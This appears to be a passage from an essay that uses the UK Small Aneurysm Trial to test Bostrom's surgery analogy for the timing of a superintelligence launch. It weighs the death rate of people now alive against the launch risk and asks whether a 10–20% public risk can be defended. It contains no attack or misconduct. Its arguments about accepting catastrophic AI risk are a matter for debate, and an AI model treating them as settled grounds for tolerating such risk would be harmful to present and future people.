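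The UK Small Aneurysm Trial (1998) compared early surgery for small aneurysms with regular scans and surgery only if the aneurysm grew. Early surgery killed about 6% of patients within 30 days and gave no overall survival advantage. Small aneurysms burst at a rate of roughly 1% a year, so most patients could safely wait. The risk worth accepting from an operation on the same artery therefore depends heavily on the danger of waiting.

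This supports the explanation based on delay but gives little reason to hurry. People now alive die at a rate of about 0.8% a year, which is much closer to the risk from a small aneurysm than from a burst one. A larger benefit from superintelligence would hardly change the best time to launch. Bostrom's comparison with surgery for a fatal condition therefore fits the very old and the sick much better than it fits most people.

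Surgeons also know the death rate from thousands of earlier operations, whereas a launch has no such record. The nuclear regulator's draft principles state that people "present and future" must have adequate protection, but the person-affecting model leaves future people out. Great harm from delay can explain why a target of 1 in 10,000 is too strict for a planner who counts only people now alive. To defend a risk of 10% or 20% to the public, an advocate would also have to justify leaving out future generations and show that further safety work would be slow.
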